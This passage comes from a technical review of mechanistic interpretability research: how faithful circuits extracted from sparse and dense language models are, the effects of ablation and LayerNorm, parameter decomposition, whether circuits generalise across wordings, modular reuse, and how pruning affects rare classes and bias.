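The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the size difference was less.

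The circuits also looked interpretable. In the question circuit, for instance, an attention head adds up a signal that is positive for words such as "do" and "why" and negative for pronouns, giving more weight to earlier words. The total is therefore positive for "do you" and negative for "you do", which is a sensible way to tell a question from a statement.

Drori then tested whether circuits like this one described the full models.

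### Where the circuits and the models disagreed

The first test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to output "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The same extraction method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that put more than 95% probability on the required word. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the size of a circuit does give some information about what the model learned. But the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, and the method still found a circuit for it just by switching nodes off.

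In a circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, an important step was missing. The full model has an attention head that looks back strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit used the same head but contained none of the nodes that supply its queries and keys. Drori's ablation sets missing nodes to zero, so every token gets the same attention:

$$e^{q k_t} = e^0 = 1 \quad \text{for every token } t.$$

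The circuit worked anyway, because the values it used were large for names and close to zero for other words. In an invented example, if the value is −8 at "leo" and 0 at seven other tokens, averaging them evenly gives −1, which still has the right sign for a male name. The full model can't be using this method, since its head doesn't average evenly.

Some nodes also changed their roles:

- One node in a circuit for the two-name task was negative for female names. In the full model, it was positive for male names.
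- Another node in a circuit for that task indicated the gender of the first name at the end of the sentence, where the circuit needed it. In the full model, its activation there didn't depend on the first name.
- A node in a question circuit separated questions from other sentences. In the full model, it didn't.

Anyone who labelled these nodes from the circuit alone would have the wrong labels for the model.

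Ordinary pruning can also change, or even reverse, what the surviving parts do. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned 30% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 by magnitude. This left in place all 26 attention heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified, but the heads that normally promote the right name now suppressed it. The model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time.

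### The pronoun test

Two rules can solve the two-name task, and they give the same answers on some sentences. The first rule outputs the pronoun that matches the first name, and the second outputs the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. In a sentence where Leo went to the shop and Mia urged somebody, both rules give "him". If Alex, treated here as a male name, replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her".

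Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. The full model chose the right pronoun 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times, with a different random starting mask and data order each time, and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss.

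Many of these 77 circuits almost never gave the right pronoun when the names had the same gender. They used only the rule based on the second name. The search did not favour the model's own rule, because both rules worked equally well on the sentences it used. Circuits from different runs could also behave in opposite ways on the new sentences, even though the model and settings were the same.

The full model may use both rules to some extent, which would fit its slightly lower accuracy on same-gender sentences. In that case the failed circuits would be real but minor parts of the model. They would still be poor explanations because they leave out what the model mostly relies on.

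These failures don't necessarily apply to the circuits that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published. Drori set ablated nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activation. Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, though pronoun matching would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had also used their bracket circuit to correctly predict a mistake by the full model, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a low loss.

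Drori faults the extraction method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the extraction method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

Finding such a measure isn't simple. Drori ablated each node of the full model separately to find the 20 most important, then counted how many of them each circuit contained. Every circuit scored badly. But many of the missing nodes were active nearly everywhere and seemed uninterpretable. Drori suspects that they only keep later activations in their usual range, as a constant would.

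### How rescaling strengthens a small circuit

Tiny circuits score so well partly because of a step called LayerNorm. Before each block, and again before the final prediction, most transformers divide the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing nodes usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever is left.

The following invented numbers leave out constant factors and a step that centres the stream around zero:

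1. In the full model, five nodes each add 1 to the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 5. All the other nodes together contribute 12 in unrelated directions.
2. The size of the stream is $\sqrt{5^2 + 12^2} = 13$. After division, the signal for the right answer is $5/13 \approx 0.38$.
3. A circuit keeps one of the five nodes and very little else, so the stream contains 1 in the right direction and 0.75 in unrelated ones. Its size is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$.
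4. After division, the circuit's signal is $1/1.25 = 0.8$.

The circuit produces about twice the full model's signal from a fifth of the evidence. If we freeze the divisor at 13, its value in the full model, the circuit's signal falls to $1/13 \approx 0.08$, and the circuit must include all five nodes to reach the full model's 0.38.

Drori confirmed that the residual stream before the last LayerNorm was smaller in the pruned models. With the LayerNorm divisors frozen at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss, as the example would suggest.

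Freezing had mixed effects on the pronoun test. Frozen circuits did better than ordinary circuits on same-gender sentences in the model with 3,072 channels in its residual stream, but worse in the model with 1,024. The worse result surprised Drori. Luck may explain it, because each set of 100 runs used a single group of settings chosen beforehand. Drori still thinks freezing is the right thing to do, but it doesn't make circuits faithful by itself.

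The same amplification occurs in ordinary language models when researchers remove a single attention head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out its effect on the logit of the correct next word, which is the score the model gives the word before it converts scores to probabilities. If the head affects nothing else except the final LayerNorm, the logit changes by

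$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d,$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio of the divisors is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution.

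They measured this ratio for one head in the small language model Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the right word even though the head had been supporting it. This is another reason to be cautious about Drori's use of zero ablation.

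### Parts that cancel out

Researchers use the term self-repair when later parts of a model seem to compensate for a part that someone has removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. Rushing and Nanda found the same for single attention heads in several families of models, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. LayerNorm may explain about 30% of self-repair.

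According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, much of this apparent repair occurs because later components were already counteracting the one removed. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later component normally responds by subtracting 2. If we remove the first, the second no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 1. This looks like repair, but the later component has only stopped subtracting. In four language models, 68 of the 81 later components they examined responded in proportion to the strength of the earlier signal, as this account predicts. The evidence comes from one task about judging facts.

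When nodes have opposing effects, it is easy to find a small circuit that gives the right answer but leaves out nodes that affect the output. Suppose three nodes outside a circuit contribute +4, −3 and −1 to a score. Ablating all three leaves the score unchanged because their contributions add up to zero, so the circuit looks complete without them. But ablating only the first lowers the score by 4, and ablating only the second raises it by 3.

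In another comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting up models' weights warned that zero or mean ablation in a large network can produce almost any result with very few nodes left, because the search can pick removed nodes whose effects cancel in just the right way. A search that can remove thousands of nodes has many such combinations to choose from.

### Random and adversarial ablation

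The commenter suggests removing different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once. If those nodes don't matter, the output should stay the same whichever of them we remove. In the example with three nodes, leaving in only the second and third would lower the score by 4 and reveal the problem.

Nobody can check every combination, since $n$ removed nodes have $2^n$ subsets. One option is to remove a random selection each time. The stricter option is adversarial ablation:

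1. Choose the nodes to keep.
2. Let a second optimisation, the adversary, choose which of the other nodes to ablate and which to leave running, so as to make the loss as high as possible.
3. Accept the circuit only if it still performs well.

Removing nodes at random can give very different results from letting an adversary choose which ones to remove. Suppose 100 nodes lie outside a circuit, half of them contributing +1 and half −1. If each node has an even chance of being kept, the total of those kept is typically within about 5 of zero. An adversary can remove all the positive nodes and keep all the negative ones, for a total of −50.

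According to the commenter, this test also removes the need to freeze LayerNorm. In the earlier example, the adversary could restore the unrelated contribution of 12, which would cut the circuit's signal from 0.8 to about 0.08.

But an adversary with too much freedom can break a faithful circuit by exploiting small random effects that happen to line up on one input. The commenter's group therefore requires the adversary to use the same ablations for a whole batch of inputs.

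### Splitting the weights instead of the neurons

Parameter decomposition builds this test into its search for a network's parts. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components and looks for components that can be removed whenever an input doesn't need them. A component can spread over many neurons and share them with other components.

The earlier example of superposition shows why this might help. Three features shared two neurons, so no division of the neurons could separate them. But the matrix that writes the features into the neurons divides easily:

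$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\[2pt] 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\[2pt]0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-\tfrac12&0\\[2pt]0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&0&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix on the right handles one feature. When only the first feature is present, the other two matrices multiply zeros, so removing one or both changes nothing.

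Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They wanted components that are as simple as possible and add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any input. They explained that these aims aren't enough, because someone could invent small expert networks unrelated to the original and add one last component equal to the original weights minus all the experts. The components would still add up to the original weights, and each task would need only one expert. So they also required that the components an input doesn't need be removable in any combination, fully or partly. The invented experts would fail this test because leaving a second one in place would disrupt the first.

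Their method recovered the known parts of several toy models, but it was expensive and they could only estimate whether it met the requirement. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper and tested removability directly. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. A small trained function estimates how important each piece is for the current input, as a number $g$ from 0 to 1. During training, the procedure multiplies the piece by

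$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with $g = 1$ always stays at full strength, and a piece with $g = 0$ can end up anywhere between full strength and nothing. Training penalises both changes in the network's output and high values of $g$, so a piece should count as important only if the network needs it.

The method worked on toy models on which the earlier one had failed, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues added an adversary and decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

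### What removable components offer

Parameter decomposition defines independence differently from approaches based on weak links or a narrow interface. It counts components as independent if, on each input, the network can do without any combination of the ones it doesn't need. Two independent components may use all the same neurons, and they may interact strongly when active together. Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs.

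The practical benefit is that explanations should combine. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, a network containing both sets should give about the right output on both. The circuits that Mondorf and colleagues merged didn't reliably combine this way, since adding the circuit for swapping symbols damaged the one for reversing them.

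The decomposition split the language model into about 10,000 pieces, of which an average token needed 205, or about 2%. Many pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. Removing unneeded pieces by random amounts raised the loss to 2.84, which the model had reached after about 27% of its training. Keeping only the pieces with some importance raised it to 2.94, which the model had reached after about 12%.

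The pieces reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but they are not fully removable. Under the adversary, the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the model's original and altered predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 after 160 steps. Altering some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore changes the output drastically.

### Six pieces or 150

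Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how much the strictness of the test affects the size of a circuit. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the pieces responsible once by removing all the others and once with random and adversarial ablation. The table shows the probability of "her" in each case.

| Pieces kept | All others removed | Others removed by random amounts | Others removed by an adversary |
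|---|---|---|---|
| 6, from simple removal | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, from random and adversarial ablation | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two readable routes. One carries the information that "princess" is female forward through an attention layer, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely after it. An adversary can completely destroy the circuit's prediction using only pieces the circuit leaves out as irrelevant, even though the circuit is excellent by the usual standard, being tiny, understandable and able to work when "lady" replaces "princess". A search that used random ablation alone found 14 pieces, and these also failed against the adversary.

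The small circuit is real, since its pieces are almost exactly the most influential ones in the two main routes of the larger set. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it lacks the pieces that suppress other answers. Even the larger set is incomplete, because it gives "her" a probability close to 1 when everything else is removed, while the full model's probability is much lower.

Related predictions shared many pieces. The strict search kept 160 pieces for "The prince lost" and 150 for "princess". The two sets had 95 pieces in common at the same positions in the sentence, a Jaccard index of 0.44.

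This circuit was 25 times larger under the strict test. Gao and colleagues counted connections and found that sparse training made circuits about 16 times smaller. A stricter search could change that comparison considerably if it affected sparse and dense models differently.

It is also unclear how strict the test should be. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring only enough resistance to an adversary for the ablations and edits that people actually want to make, since requiring complete resistance could exclude good explanations over rare and unimportant effects. In one edit of this kind, they changed the model's predictions of emoticons by rewriting a single piece by hand.

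Knowing which pieces the network needs for an input also doesn't explain how those pieces work together. The links in the graph for "her" are estimates of how sensitive one piece is to another on that sentence, and the estimates can be poor where the network is strongly non-linear. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not yet explained the model's full computation, even for the few sentences they studied.

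## Whether the modules hold on new data

Researchers usually find a circuit from a few hundred examples, often written to a single template, and then present it as how the network does a task. New data can undermine that claim in three ways. The circuit may not describe what the network does on other examples, as happened in Drori's pronoun test. The network may handle new cases badly because it has a separate part for each kind of case instead of one it reuses. And if researchers pruned the network before studying it, the pruned network may no longer behave like the original on unusual inputs.

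### A known circuit on changed sentences

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small supplies the right name through a procedure that drops any name occurring twice, so the procedure should fail if both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this prediction by adding a remark about Mary. In their example, John and Mary go to the shop, Mary is happy, and John hands a drink to somebody. A longer version mentions Mary three times.

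They measured how far the score for the right name, "Mary", exceeded the score for "John":

| Times the sentence mentions Mary | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

A lead of 2.118 means odds of $e^{2.118} \approx 8.3$ to 1, so the full model still favoured Mary by about 89% to 11%. The circuit alone did better than the full model on both kinds of changed sentence, although the procedure it supposedly carries out can't solve either.

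The circuit succeeded because the ablation left the heads that detect repeated names able to detect only John's repetition. In the full model, these heads receive information about both names, and a later head divides its attention between Mary and John. In the original sentences only John is repeated, so the circuit includes only the route that starts at John's second mention. With every other route ablated, the circuit suppresses John whatever else the sentence contains.

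Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the changed sentences. These contained every node of the original circuit and added only connections from the extra words. Their connections overlapped with the original ones by 92% and 85%. This reuse supports the hope that the parts need to be studied only once. But anyone who ran the original circuit alone would have badly overestimated the model's performance on the new sentences.

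### Different wordings, different circuits

Broader tests found less reuse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used 32 variants of four tasks: supplying the right name, adding two numbers, recalling which object is in which box, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. The study found a circuit for each variant and tried it on other variants of the same task, in up to three language models. It counted a failure if the borrowed circuit was clearly less faithful than the variant's own.

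Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. A one-way transfer can be harmless, since a circuit that handles three names may contain everything needed for two. But faithfulness sometimes fell sharply. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 for faithfulness on questions about the first object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions also overlapped more, with Jaccard indices of 0.60 to 0.76, than those for the first and eighth positions, at 0.41. If the model looked up every position by the same rule, the distance between positions should not affect either measure.

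Searching on more varied data doesn't necessarily help, because the search may just pool several mechanisms into a circuit that is faithful on the whole dataset but isn't a single module. The researchers showed this by searching on an equal mix of arithmetic and box questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as each task's own circuit. But the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to both tasks' circuits, 15% only to the arithmetic circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, and 2% to neither.

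Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found circuits in GPT-2 small for individual sentences that tested subject-verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In one case, the researchers took the circuit found for a sentence about senators and tested it on a sentence about teachers and parents. The full model gave the intended verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong form. The sentence's own circuit gave the intended form 0.07 more, and the circuit from the senators sentence gave it 0.22 less.

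That is a single example, but it shows what can happen if someone edits a circuit and the model then meets an unfamiliar wording. Wu and colleagues go further and argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in an unlimited number of ways. That seems too strong, since all those phrasings could still rely on a few circuits.

Wu and colleagues also report different circuits for different templates in the naming task, which seems to contradict the reuse that Nainani and colleagues found. But Nainani and colleagues compared circuits for whole sets of closely related sentences, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences with more varied wording. Wu and colleagues' naming circuits in GPT-2 small also matched the model poorly even with 20% of its connections, so differences between them are weaker evidence against reuse.

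Some of the variation comes from the search, not the model. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a sentence for which a standard search failed to find a faithful circuit, although small circuits found from paraphrases of the sentence worked on it. Running several searches and keeping the most faithful circuit can also fail. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the more faithful one sometimes did worse on held-out prompts. In those cases, for one search method with zero ablation, choosing by faithfulness lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

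### Changed templates in weight-sparse models

A model trained to be sparse might depend less on wording, if having fewer connections forced it to use the same ones for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this with two tasks on the models that Gao and colleagues released. One task was to close a string with the right quotation mark in many kinds of code, such as function calls, print statements and loops. The other was to choose what follows "else" or "elif", two Python keywords for alternative branches. The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits for examples with different templates.

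| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights, a quarter of activations allowed | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Among the sparse models without a limit on activations, overlap grew as the number of nonzero weights fell, but it also grew between circuits for the two different tasks. The sparser models may therefore be using the same parts for more purposes instead of merging several methods into one. The 3.7-million model matches the dense one most closely in test loss, and its circuits overlapped no more than the dense model's.

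This is only weak evidence against the simple string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues described. Wu and colleagues gave every circuit about 5.2% of the connections between the model's components, which was enough to reproduce the models' behaviour almost perfectly. The circuits probably contained more connections than necessary, and the extra ones could differ between templates even if the essential ones stayed the same.

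### The same score with different generalisation

A circuit search can also go wrong when the data are ordinary sentences instead of templates. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied BERT, an earlier language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another. For many examples, the model can get the right answer by answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. A separate test set, HANS, contains pairs for which this shortcut fails, such as "The doctor advised the president" followed by "The president advised the doctor".

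Bhaskar and colleagues used learned masks with mean ablation to remove half of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks, though the masks never removed an MLP block. They repeated this with 12 random seeds, and all 12 subnetworks came within 3 points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary sentences. But the subnetworks differed greatly on HANS. For example, on pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, while the full model scored 33.0%.

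Different subnetworks also failed on different sentences. The one that scored 50.2% on the "if" sentences scored 19.5% on sentences with the subject and object swapped. Another scored 18.0% on the "if" sentences and 41.4% on the swapped ones. The full model scored 86.7% on the swapped sentences, so neither subnetwork shows how the full model handles them. The ordinary test did not reveal this.

One possible explanation is that the model contains competing modules, one that uses the shortcut and one that understands the sentences. The overlap between subnetworks argues against this. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including 12 sparser ones that had lost 70% of their parts and almost never resisted the shortcut. If each of those 12 had kept a random 30% of BERT's 144 heads, the expected number in common would be

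$$144 \times 0.3^{12} \approx 0.00008.$$

Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both sentences, which is the information the shortcut needs. One might expect that removing them would make the model rely less on the shortcut, but the opposite happened:

| Heads ablated in the full model | Ordinary sentences | Swapped subject and object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
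| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three of the nine together | 80.4% | 3.6% |

The parts that recognise misleading overlap evidently depend on the parts that detect overlap. The smallest subnetwork that matched the model on HANS also grew as the model learned to generalise. It should have shrunk if the model had switched to a simpler module. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model generalises by adding heads that build on the shortcut. They found similar results in RoBERTa and, with some differences, GPT-2, but caution that much larger models may learn differently.

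### Learning addition twice

In BERT, then, handling harder cases involved reusing parts that handle the easy ones. Csordás and colleagues found that several other types of network fail to reuse parts even when two tasks are identical. They look for two properties in a modular network, both of which are matters of degree. Specialisation means using different modules for very different functions, and reuse means using the same module whenever the same function is needed.

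One experiment tested specialisation in networks trained to add or multiply two-digit numbers and keep the last two digits of the result. One was an ordinary feedforward network and the other an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, with an extra input to specify which to perform. The masks for the two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the middle, so there was some specialisation, but it was far from complete. Removing the weights used for addition left multiplication at 69% accuracy in the feedforward network and 6% in the LSTM.

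The test of reuse, called double addition, gave each network two pairs of numbers and asked for both sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, since the same neurons can't compute two different sums at once. Csordás and colleagues then found the weights needed for one sum, removed them, and tested both:

| Weights removed | Feedforward, $a+b$ | Feedforward, $c+d$ | LSTM, $a+b$ | LSTM, $c+d$ |
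|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those needed for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those needed for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Guessing would give 1%. The networks had learned addition twice, in two nearly independent modules.

The feedforward result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the two sums can't share weights at the inputs and outputs. When the researchers removed weights only from the hidden layers, accuracy on the other sum fell to about 62% in the feedforward network but stayed at 97% or more in the LSTM.

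The masks can detect sharing. Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other, so that the hidden layers of the feedforward network could no longer distinguish the pairs. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers.

Sharing was also rare in a sequence of tasks that each scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a different way. A network could learn a new first layer to unscramble the image and reuse all the other layers, but new tasks shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones until the network ran out of free weights. Strongly biasing the masks towards old weights increased sharing in the later layers, so reuse was possible but didn't happen by default.

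Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring $c$ and $d$ to it in the same format as $a$ and $b$, then send the result to a different output. An ordinary network has to do this with the same kind of weights that transform the data, so learning a second adder may be easier. This also weakens the earlier argument that sharing takes fewer connections, because that calculation left out the connections needed for routing.

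### When separate modules are a bad sign

The pruned adder from the start is also a double-addition network. Its two halves are perfectly separate and easy to study, but they do the same job, so clean separation can mean that a network has learned the same operation twice. Suppose a larger network of this kind were trained on numbers up to 99 for $a+b$ but only up to 50 for $c+d$. If it used one shared adder, training on the first pair could help with larger numbers in the second, whereas with two separate adders, nothing learned in one half can help the other.

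Csordás and colleagues looked for this failure in SCAN, a dataset of written commands that a network must translate into moves, so that "jump twice" becomes two jumps. In one version, "jump" appears only by itself in the training examples but is combined with other words in the test examples. Networks trained this way usually fail the test. They may have learned reusable rules without connecting "jump" to them, or learned patterns instead of rules.

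To separate these explanations, the researchers trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all commands, including combinations with "jump". They then froze the weights and trained masks on the restricted training examples. If the networks used general rules, the masks should have kept everything needed for "jump twice", because "walk twice" needs the rule for "twice" and "jump" alone needs the word's meaning. Instead, the masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jumping move. Some weights therefore seemed to be specific to particular combinations, even though the same rules cover all of them.

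Transformers trained on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems, gave a similar result. The five tasks were addition and subtraction, linear equations, differentiation, sorting, and collecting terms. The researchers trained each network on easy, medium and hard problems, then trained masks on easy problems alone. Accuracy on hard problems fell in every task. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets also contain some easy problems.

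These results depend on the masks preserving the network's own method. Drori's pronoun test showed that masks found by searching on narrow data may not do this. Csordás and colleagues partly addressed the concern by masking only half of a network's layers. The masked layers still worked with the unmasked ones in nearly every case, which makes it less likely that the masks created new operations but doesn't rule out a change of method on SCAN.

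There is also evidence of reuse in language models. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, are part of circuits for different tasks. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports three case studies in which how consistently a model used the same circuit across inputs helped predict whether it would generalise, for example to longer problems or new combinations. This fits the argument that generalisation depends on reuse, although a correlation can't show that stable circuits cause generalisation.

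### What pruning changes

Pruning a network to make it easier to study may also change it in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. If a classifier has 100 equally common classes and pruning lowers its accuracy by 40 percentage points on two of them, its average accuracy falls by only 0.8 points.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues looked for individual images whose classification pruning affects. They trained many networks with and without pruning and recorded each group's most common prediction for each image. If the two predictions differed, they called the image a pruning identified exemplar. The method doesn't require correct labels, so it finds changes in behaviour and not only new mistakes.

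*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reviews what followed. Hooker and colleagues went on to find that compression worsens the treatment of underrepresented groups, and Tran and colleagues traced uneven damage to differences in gradient norms, which measure how steeply each group's error changes as the weights change. A simplified calculation shows why rare groups are vulnerable. Suppose a rare group makes up 5% of the data, and training has minimised the average error. The two groups' gradients must then cancel:

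$$0.05\,g_{\text{rare}} + 0.95\,g_{\text{common}} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |g_{\text{rare}}| = 19\,|g_{\text{common}}|.$$

If the gradients aren't zero, a small change to the weights changes the rare group's error, up or down, by 19 times as much as the common group's. Pruning often makes large changes, so this ratio is only a rough guide to its effect.

Individual classes can also depend on their own weights. When Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a simple convolutional network and by almost 100% for some classes in a much deeper one. Most other classes lost little. When the masks were trained without "airplane", the simple network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often have a similar blue background. Pruning that removed such weights would harm one class and leave the rest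 almost intact. Zhang's repairs to pruned vision transformers support this, since restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class.

Pruning doesn't always harm some groups more than others. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with results that vary by method, field and group. Tran and colleagues found that moderate pruning need not increase bias, but that disparities can appear at high sparsity. In one study of speech models, removing rows of weights reduced bias.

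The pruning method also matters in language models. Huang and Fayek (2025), in *Less Is More?*, tested three pruning methods on three models that summarised people's opinions. The method affected fairness more than the sample of text used to decide which weights to remove did. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) added a term to the pruning objective that compares paired inputs, which improved results on two bias tests across nine language models without harming their general performance. Both studies measure differences between social groups, so they don't show whether the same methods protect other rare cases.

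The damage matters for interpretability even when average accuracy remains acceptable. The sparsest subnetworks in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments still judged 74% to 76% of ordinary sentences correctly, but they had lost nearly all ability to resist the shortcut. Someone who studied only those subnetworks would conclude that BERT had never learned to resist it. Researchers can look for such gaps with Hooker and colleagues' method, which can compare pruned and unpruned networks on new, unlabelled data.
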